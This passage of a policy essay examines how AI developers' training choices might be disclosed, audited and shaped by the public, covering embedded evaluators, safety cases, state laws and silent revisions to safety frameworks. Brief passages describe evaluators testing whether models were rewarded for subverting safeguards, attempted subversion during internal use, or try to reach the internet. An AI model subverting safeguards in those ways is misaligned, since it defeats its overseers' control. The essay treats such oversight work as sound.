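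Developers and evaluators also disagreed about publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

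In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information.

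Anthropic has not placed training environments off limits, so METR may be able to find out how the company divides its training. But METR's task is to assess risk, so it would have good reason to ask about 500 vulnerability tasks and little reason to count the tasks that involve invoices.

The independent researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic may also lack the time. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a reply from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

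OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can sample the model's attempts at training tasks. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to check claims about its models' abilities and safeguards.

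With a random sample of attempts, METR could estimate the run's training mix for itself, but its agreement covers a different question. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

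### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

A safety case for training has to justify the run itself, while the model is still changing. To restart a paused run, for example, a developer might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that staff would notice if it tried, and that no grader rewards it for getting around safeguards. The developer could hardly support the last claim without describing the graders.

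Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is organised similarly. Apollo will test four claims, the first being that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards. It will then examine whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Anyone who reviewed such a safety case would learn only part of the training mix. The developer would have to justify its 500 vulnerability tasks, because they affect how dangerous the run is, but it could leave out almost all mention of the 3,500 office tasks. A run that taught a model only bookkeeping could have an excellent safety case, because bookkeeping poses little danger.

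### Trade secrets and copying

Developers can object that their training mix is a trade secret. The talks over embedded evaluators suggest that this conflict is real, because a reviewer may need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property. The commitments that sixteen companies signed in 2024 let them withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". As Belfield points out, this means somebody has to weigh the commercial harm against the benefit to society, and a company can't settle the matter just by calling something secret.

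The broad share of training devoted to each skill seems less sensitive than the tasks themselves. Competitors can already guess some of these shares from a developer's advertisements. The public table doesn't need to include details they can't guess, such as which vendor wrote the best tasks or how the rubrics work.

Publishing even broad shares might let rivals copy a training mix that the developer paid to discover. Suppose the developer spent $10 million on experiments before it settled on 47% coding, 14% office work and 39% vulnerabilities. A competitor could read the result for free, and the developer would have less reason to pay for future experiments.

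Rivals already copy each other through the vendors they share, but slowly and incompletely. A published mix would reach all competitors at once. They would particularly value a list of the products that had worked, which is a good reason to give vendors' names only to a regulator.

AI 2040 goes further and welcomes some copying, arguing that a company has less reason to race for a better method if it can't keep the method to itself. This argument depends on the plan's assumption that there is an agreement to slow AI development. Without one, publication might only help developers who are behind catch up faster.

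The developer could also delay publishing its training mix. If it waited six months, competitors would get an older mix, but bookkeepers would have six months less to prepare.

### The three disclosure fallacies

A developer could willingly disclose its training mix and still achieve little. In a January 2026 paper on data transparency, Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies that lead to this result.

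Lawmakers often demand information that doesn't serve their purpose, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Someone who wants to know whether a dataset represents society, for example, needs the whole dataset or a large random sample, not a summary. Bookkeepers could learn from a published mix that models are being trained to do their work, but a reviewer would have to read the rubrics to find one that discourages a model from telling tenants about free legal help. Lawmakers should therefore decide whom they want to help before specifying what developers must disclose.

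The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. American food labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

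California's training data law may be harder still to enforce, because it names no enforcement agency. State lawyers would probably have to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers name a responsible agency, fund it properly and set proportionate penalties. A training mix rule would need the same provisions, along with officials who can tell an accounting task from a hacking task.

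Accurate information can also fail to change anything, which is the impact gap. Shen and colleagues give the example of US federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers. Customers also need an alternative, which they may not have if every developer trains its models in much the same way.

Customers may be the wrong people to hold a developer to account for its training mix. Cancelling her subscription won't let a bookkeeper stop a developer from automating her job, and her employer may be happy with the model. Disclosure would help her mainly if a union, journalist or legislator used the figures to question the developer. Shen and colleagues also favour disclosure rules that equip journalists, academics and non-profits to interpret the information for everyone else.

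Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After American law required food producers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. Under a rule on hacking tasks, developers could mark all their coding tasks as possibly relevant to hacking, and readers could not pick out the 500 that matter.

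A developer could also hide vulnerability tasks in another category. A task that ends with a repaired program is arguably a coding task. If the developer moved 400 of the 500 vulnerability tasks into coding, the reported share of computing for vulnerabilities would fall from 39% to 8%, and the share for coding would rise from 47% to 78%. A rule could make this harder by defining categories by the skills a task exercises and requiring developers to count a task under every category that fits. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, which is awkward but more informative.

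### Checking a reported mix

It is practically impossible to check a reported training mix by examining the finished model. Shen and colleagues conclude that people with access only to the model can't verify even simple facts, such as the rough number of items in its training data. A reviewer would need the developer's records.

A reviewer could start checking the developer's disclosure against its purchase records. If the developer reports 100 vulnerability tasks but its invoices list 500, it has to account for the other 400. The reviewer can compare the invoices with the vendor's copies, so the developer couldn't easily falsify them without the vendor's help. But an invoice doesn't prove that the developer used the tasks, and tasks built in-house have no invoice.

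Computing logs can show how much training took place. Suppose the developer reports $14.4 million of computing for coding, $4.2 million for office work and $2.4 million for vulnerabilities, a total of $21 million. If the logs for the whole run add up to $30.6 million, the report leaves out $9.6 million. Belfield recommends a similar check for pre-training, in which outsiders test whether a run's duration, computing power and quantity of data are consistent.

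Logs won't expose every trick, because they may identify an environment only by the name the developer gave it. If the developer relabelled 400 vulnerability tasks as coding, its logs would match its report, and the reviewer would have to read some of the tasks to find the mislabelling. The coding category would contain 6,400 tasks, one in sixteen of them mislabelled, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one mislabelled task about 96% of the time.

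This works only if the sample comes from a complete list. A developer could leave a set of tasks off the list, and the reviewer might notice only some computing that the listed tasks don't account for. The staff who built the missing tasks or ran the training are the most likely to know about them.

Those staff may be afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

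The rules for evaluators also affect how useful such testimony can be. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

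Suppose a researcher at OpenAI told Apollo that a set of hacking tasks was missing from the list. Apollo could search the training data and records it has access to, and publish the finding if they confirmed her account. Otherwise, Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm that the tasks exist. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear legal protection for whistleblowers, which would make it safer for her to go to a regulator instead.

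## The case for judging results instead of training choices

Checking what a developer says it trained a model on requires the developer's records and often its staff's help, but anyone who can use the finished model can test it. Some people therefore think developers should be free to train models on whatever they like and then answer for what the models can do and how they behave. Driving examiners similarly check whether a learner can drive safely without asking how many lessons she spent on parking.

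A model's skills affect people the same way however it learned them. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, patients are in equal danger whether it learned from vulnerability tasks, ordinary coding practice or text on the internet. When a model is judged by test results, its developer can't make that danger look smaller by relabelling hacking tasks as coding. Disclosing test results also reveals less to competitors than disclosing the training mix, and gives officials fewer chances to push training toward their own ends.

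### What its supporters propose

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed rules close to this position. They would apply only to the largest developers, perhaps those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each would publish a system card with its test results and a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover staff who reported such lies.

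Under these rules, the public would learn what a developer's tests found about dangerous skills, but not how much the model was trained on them. The rules would suit Anthropic, which already publishes both kinds of document. Anthropic points out that other leading developers do something similar, and argues that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures later.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says it wants developers to publish much more about risk. It proposes risk reports that gather all the important evidence on whether a company's AI could cause a catastrophe, including safety incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review each report, comment on any redactions and ask for more information.

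Redwood Research prefers this to a safety case because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. An opponent could reply that the developer should bear the burden of proof, since a company can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass it. If it then reported no evidence of danger, that would seem like permission to continue. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof but expects that, in practice, they would write bad safety cases and carry on. It also considers some other kinds of disclosure useful, so it could consistently support publishing the training mix.

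Perault's *AI Model Facts* makes the most modest proposal, a fact sheet listing basic details such as a model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages and results on well-established benchmarks. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI start-ups and would gain if they had less paperwork. He argues that broader disclosure requirements favour large companies, which may have thousands of lawyers, and that many such requirements would violate the US Constitution. Courts generally let the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. But a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws that required companies to give opinions on contested subjects, such as the risks their products pose to children.

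This legal argument may be stronger against risk reports than against disclosing a training mix. Perault thinks a duty to speculate about future risks would probably be unconstitutional. The number of accounting tasks a developer used is a fact, although a company could still dispute which tasks count as accounting.

### How well a training mix predicts skills

The case for judging results assumes that outsiders can learn more from testing a finished model than from knowing its training mix. The mix would be a good guide to a model's skills if practice in one field improved only that field, but it becomes less useful the more that practice carries over to other fields.

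In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a small, 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Each copy practised on about 5,000 problems in its subject, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. They then tested every copy on all four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points between the first and last steps of training.

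| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| **Science** | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| **Logic** | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| **Puzzles** | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practising logic improved a copy's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics would have. Someone who knew only what the copy had practised would hardly guess this, especially as mathematics practice added only 9 points in logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics before post-training, so almost any practice brought out the skill. If so, outsiders would also need to know about that earlier training to interpret a training mix.

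Agents that act in simulated environments seem to carry over less of what they learn. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments included an online shop, a search engine and a simulated household. The larger model's score rose by an average of about 41 points in the environment it was trained in, but only 3.4 points in the others.

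Some of the effects behind those averages were large. Search practice raised the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because shopping also involves searching. Practice in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the shop score from 28.6 to about 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. A developer could truthfully disclose "navigation practice", and customers would still not know that the model had become worse at shopping.

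The vendor Surge AI reports broader gains from its own environment. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, its researchers Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. The model's success rate on a separate test, with tasks such as grading coursework and managing servers, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. However, the team trained only one model, and Surge AI benefits if customers believe its environments improve many skills at once.

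These experiments partly support the premise. Testing a model is a better way to find out whether it is good at mathematics or hacking than reading its training mix. The mix is more informative about skills like logic, which in the first experiment improved greatly only with direct practice. Unlike a test score, the mix can also show what a developer was trying to teach.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

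Three American states have passed laws that leave the training mix to developers and focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Violators can face civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

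SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model has skills that could contribute to such an incident, but it doesn't have to say whether it deliberately trained the model in them.

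New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires the largest developers to write a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two laws, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, but adds independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether companies comply with their frameworks. New York legislators had planned similar audits but dropped them because of industry opposition.

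OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. A month earlier, OpenAI had endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. OpenAI later told state senators that it did not support the shield. The provision matters to holding developers responsible for results because a shielded developer could choose its training freely and still escape lawsuits over harm its models caused.

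### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Each company also promises to have an internal team check these controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

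The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so companies could choose auditors and tests that suit them. The signatories plan to meet to agree on standards, and they accept that turning the accord's steps into law may make sense later.

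The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it could lead a company to notice a dangerous skill while the model is still acquiring it. But the company could do this without telling anyone how much of the training went to hacking.

Neither the accord nor the three state laws cover useful skills that a developer leaves untrained. A developer could follow an excellent framework, pass every audit and still never train its model to explain medicines. The accord and the laws don't help bookkeepers either, because a model that does bookkeeping well is a success by their measures. A developer can answer for its results only if someone has decided which results are bad, and these legislators and companies have done so mainly for catastrophes.

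### What tests can miss

Test results come after the developer has chosen what to train the model on. This may not matter much for a dangerous skill, since the developer can still hold the model back or restrict who uses it. But a developer is unlikely to hold back a model for being very good at an ordinary skill such as bookkeeping.

Supporters of judging results can argue that tests also influence training, just as learners prepare for a driving test before they take it. If a developer knows that a model with strong hacking skills will face a long delay, it has a reason to buy fewer hacking tasks. This works only for skills that the test covers, and only if failing has consequences for the developer.

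Judging results also depends on someone choosing the right tests. After training in BabyAI, the larger model in the experiment by Xi and colleagues lost 18.3 points on the shopping task and 1.8 on search, but gained 5.6 on a crafting game and 1.6 on the household task. Its average loss was 3.2 points. If the team had left out the shopping task, it would have reported an average gain of 1.8 points and missed the largest loss.

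Knowing how a model was trained can help evaluators test the finished model better, which weakens the case for relying on tests alone. An evaluator who knew that BabyAI lists the available actions might have guessed that the model would struggle without such a list. One who learns that a large share of the training was on software vulnerabilities knows to test hacking thoroughly.

### Quiet changes to safety frameworks

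The state laws hold developers to frameworks that the developers write and can revise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would learn about these revisions from the developers' own accounts. The September study covers twelve developers' safety frameworks and traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions by the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment required, such as by raising a threshold or replacing "must" with "may".

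Developers had published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions. xAI made the other four and published none. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, which Zhu sorted by what a reader of the account would learn:

- For 140 changes (36%), the reader would learn what had changed and in which direction.
- For 134 (34%), the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject, but not the substance or direction of the change.
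- For 118 (30%), the account did not mention the change at all.

On a strict reading, developers failed to identify 64% of their material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Google DeepMind used to describe one danger threshold as AI substantially accelerating research, for instance to double the 2020 to 2024 pace. The revised version mentions only "historical rates", which makes it easier to argue that a model has not crossed the threshold. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the revision.

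The exact percentages are uncertain because no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the developers studied. On a sample of 50 commitments, coding by two further Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under the study's own coding. Zhu also stresses that a silent change is not evidence of intent to hide it.

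SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the developer can justify the revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change or a marked-up copy, which Anthropic already publishes for most of its revisions. Without either, an auditor in Illinois who checks a developer against its latest framework could end up holding it to commitments it had weakened without saying so.

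### Which rules go out of date faster

Supporters of judging results can still argue that rules about training would go out of date sooner than rules about results. The EU's template for training data already has no clear place for environments, and a rule written today about environments and graders could miss whatever developers use in three years. A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would still make sense then, however the models had learned to do it.

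However, the tests behind such a rule also become outdated, and Anthropic opposes rigid government standards partly because this happens within months. Someone would have to keep writing harder tests and deciding what score counts as dangerous.

A rule requiring developers to publish their broad training mix would not have to mention environments or graders either. Legislators would have to update its categories periodically, much as evaluators have to update their tests. The argument that rules go out of date is therefore strong against detailed rules on how to train a model, but much weaker against a requirement to publish a short report on the mix.

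## The case for giving the public a say in priorities

Giving the public a say would mean consulting people before a developer chooses which skills to train. A bookkeepers' association could read a published training mix, and an evaluator could test the finished model, but only after the developer had made that choice. Developers have run several public input exercises since 2023, almost all of them about how a model behaves rather than what it becomes able to do.

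Trump's order on "woke AI" dealt with behaviour, whereas a decision to train a model to explain medicines before training it to process invoices would deal with skills. Behaviour and skills overlap, since a model needs some skill to follow a rule about being accessible to disabled people. But a rule about behaviour mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives.

### Collective Constitutional AI

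In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, invited Americans to write principles for a chatbot. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

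Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. Software sorted them into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score only 0.475, even if the first group were twice as large, so that 80% of all participants agreed.

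*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a sizeable minority better than a simple vote would, but a need that only a few people in each group recognise would still fail.

The researchers turned the successful statements into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, an AI model compares possible answers against these instructions, and the chatbot learns to give the kind of answer that fits them best. This method can't do much to teach a skill that none of the answers show. The moderators removed a statement that the AI should be up to date with all current events, because changing the rules couldn't give the model the news. The person who wrote it was asking for an ability, and the organisers had no way to include such a request.

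The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas they tested. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company also added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, telling the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic had published most of the other principles before the exercise.

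### OpenAI's exercises

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The grants were limited to "policy questions concerning model behavior", because OpenAI could try out the answers by comparing versions of a model. One suggested question was when, if ever, assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice. But a developer could permit legal advice without training its model to give good advice. OpenAI acknowledged that people could also deliberate about AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits. It said that it did not intend the results of the grant program to be binding.

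*Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the teams' findings, is useful to anyone planning a similar exercise about skills. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools handled those languages badly. Speakers of such languages, who would gain most if AI models handled them better, may therefore be the hardest to consult.

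OpenAI formed a team to build public input into its models and published *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models then proposed changes to the rules where the two disagreed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

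OpenAI had chosen the prompts, so participants had no obvious way to ask for a new skill, but they could at least influence a public document. OpenAI still lists collective alignment as a way of gathering feedback on behaviour, and Anthropic calls its latest constitution "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". Neither company publishes a comparable document on which skills it prioritises.

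### Surveys and forums that came closer to skills

In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a pilot in which members of the American public produced a ranked list of the risks that worried them, according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. The organisers wanted the list to inform model tests and release criteria, so it could have affected which dangerous skills developers looked for.

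Companies have also consulted people about AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a deliberation it held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. One of the guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents. The answers could help a company decide what to train next. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, announced a wider forum for 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* covers the project's own part in this work and returns to the subject of behaviour, specifically how much leeway agents should have.

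Anthropic has asked the broadest questions. A version of Claude interviewed users in December 2025 for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, asking what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. In a separate survey, Anthropic (2026) asked respondents to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17.

| Exercise | Participants | Closest it came to skills |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for Anthropic's chatbot, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | A request for knowledge of current events, which moderators removed |
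| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 people per team, under the terms of the grant | When assistants should give professional advice |
| Ranking of AI risks, 2023 | Members of the US public | Which risks developers should test for |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Where users see the most value in agents |
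| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What AI would do for them, given a magic wand |
| Anthropic's survey, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Hopes for AI, and how much AI they want in 14 kinds of work |

None of the organisers appears to have asked participants which skills a developer should train first. The two Anthropic studies show how much the answers would depend on the wording. In the survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes. In the interviews, the largest group of users, about 19%, mainly wanted to do better at work, and only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty. The studies covered different people, but their questions also differed. The survey question was about hopes for AI in general, while the interview question was about what AI would do "for you".

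Even a clear survey answer can leave a developer free to do what it had planned. A developer could claim to be working towards a cure for cancer, for example, by training a model to read scientific papers, run clinical trials or automate AI research. The survey's answers about work are harder to reconcile with developers' plans. Respondents rated AI highly at research and data analysis, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in those tasks in their own jobs. A developer that follows its business customers' priorities would probably train models for those tasks anyway. Anthropic does not report changing its training as a result of the survey.

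### Ways to ask about skills

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or take part in governing it. A free chatbot lets a bookkeeper use AI but gives her no say in whether developers train it to do her job.

A citizens' assembly would give some members of the public a say in which skills AI models are trained on. Organisers pick members by lottery, and the members hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. An assembly on AI training could rank broad needs, such as help with medicines or small firms' accounts, and leave specialists to write the training tasks.

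Similar bodies have considered other technologies, with mixed results. In 1987, the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel of lay people to examine gene technology. The Danish parliament then excluded work on animals from its first biotechnology research programme, a decision close to setting a research priority. Parliament might have done this anyway, but it was able to act on the advice because it had created the board and controlled the budget.

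In 2020, a French climate convention of 150 citizens chosen by lottery recommended that the government suspend the rollout of 5G until it had assessed the effects on health and the climate. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but the government auctioned the 5G frequencies that autumn. A developer could disregard an assembly with no legal power over it at least as easily.

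Members of the public could instead sit on a body that reviews the training mix every few months. They could see confidential figures and ask why the model gets no training in policy advice. This would be closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than a survey is, especially if they could publish their objections. But a single public member would lose most disputed votes and might come to depend on the developer's staff to explain the figures.

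Surveys are cheaper and reach far more people, but counting every answer equally favours small benefits to many people over large benefits to a few. Suppose 800 of 1,000 respondents want better travel booking, which would save each of them an hour a year. The other 200 want help with their medicines, which would spare each of them ten hours of illness. Travel booking wins by four to one, but if the organisers weight the answers by hours, medicines win by 2,000 to 800. Respondents who knew about the weighting could exaggerate their needs, so the organisers would also want evidence such as clinic records.

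### Public benchmarks and open environments

People outside a company can also write tests and tasks and hope that developers use them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that about half of the evaluations published with major models measure general skills and the other half measure dangerous ones. It also wants tests of beneficial skills, such as speeding up vaccine development or defending computer networks, so that developers have something to aim for.

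A good test is already close to being a training environment, because its scoring rubric can supply the reward and its test cases can become tasks. BlueDot Impact suggests asking safety researchers to record every failure of their AI tools for a couple of weeks, then turning these failures into tests. It estimates that two people working full-time could produce a first batch in a month, and that a company might pay for a set of about 100 problems.

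Nurses could keep the same kind of record of bad explanations of medicines. Vendors usually charge $200 to $2,000 per task, so 100 tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000, which a medical charity could perhaps raise. The charity would have to keep some tasks private, since a model that has practised on all of them will do well on the test whether or not it can help a new patient. BlueDot Impact also warns against calling a general skill a safety skill. Better Python programming, for instance, helps people with all sorts of aims.

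Once the charity has written its tasks, it needs somewhere to share them. The start-up Prime Intellect runs an open Environments Hub where people can publish environments and reuse one another's. In *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Will Brown of Prime Intellect compares the hub to GitHub, where programmers share code. Prime Intellect also offers bounties for new environments. According to Barber and Denain, these have covered well-known benchmarks, AI research tasks and textbook questions.

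Anyone may contribute in principle, but these are subjects AI engineers already know. Brown describes the platform's target customers as engineers who use the latest AI tools and have "a lot of opinions about models and prompting". A retired nurse may know what a frightened patient needs to hear about a new drug, but she would probably need an engineer to build the environment. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the hub opens up development but does little to open up governance.

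The hub's users also have less reason to wait for a frontier developer. Prime Intellect sells start-ups, large companies and smaller AI developers the means to train their own models. A group of hospitals could use the nurses' tasks to train an open model for their patients. This would meet the need without changing anyone else's priorities, though the hospitals would have to pay for the training and their patients might get a weaker model.

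### From a question to a changed training mix

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on computing for post-training and promises 5% of it, or $1.5 million, to whichever need a citizens' assembly ranks first. The table shows the steps from that promise to a finished model. The developer could break the promise at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How the developer could ignore the public |
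|---|---|---|
| **1. Question** | An independent organiser asks which unmet need models should learn to serve | Allow only questions about behaviour, or offer only skills it already plans to train |
| **2. Participants** | A lottery selects 150 people, including some who never use AI | Invite only its own users |
| **3. Evidence** | Members see the current training mix and hear from nurses, bookkeepers and researchers | Withhold the mix, or call an unwelcome option impossible |
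| **4. Decision** | Members put explaining medicines in languages that few clinics offer first | Treat the decision as advice and decline it |
| **5. Tasks** | Nurses and pharmacists write 1,250 tasks with rubrics | Buy hospital billing tasks and label them "health" |
| **6. Filter** | The post-training team replaces tasks that are too hard with easier ones | Drop the hard tasks and replace none of them |
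| **7. Training** | The model practises until it has used the promised computing | Cut the number of attempts at each task |
| **8. Report** | The organiser tests the model on unseen tasks, and the developer explains any shortfall | Refuse the test, or say nothing about the result |

The filter could undermine the assembly's decision without anyone intending it. If each task takes $1,200 of computing, 1,250 tasks use the full $1.5 million, or 5% of the total. If the team drops 1,000 of them because the model nearly always fails them, the remaining 250 use only $300,000, or 1%. The team could restore the 5% by giving the model five times as many attempts at each remaining task, but the model would probably learn less than it would from 1,250 different tasks.

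OpenAI had similar discretion in its 2025 exercise. Its reviewers weighed the public's preferences against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy and practical limits. Some of this was reasonable, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider risks such as mass political persuasion.

A developer running the medicines procedure may also have good reasons to refuse, for example if the tasks turn out to teach the model to give dangerous advice about doses. It should then have to give those reasons to someone who can challenge them. An assembly usually disbands once it has reported, so the developer would have to explain its refusal to a standing body.

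### Employees who want a say

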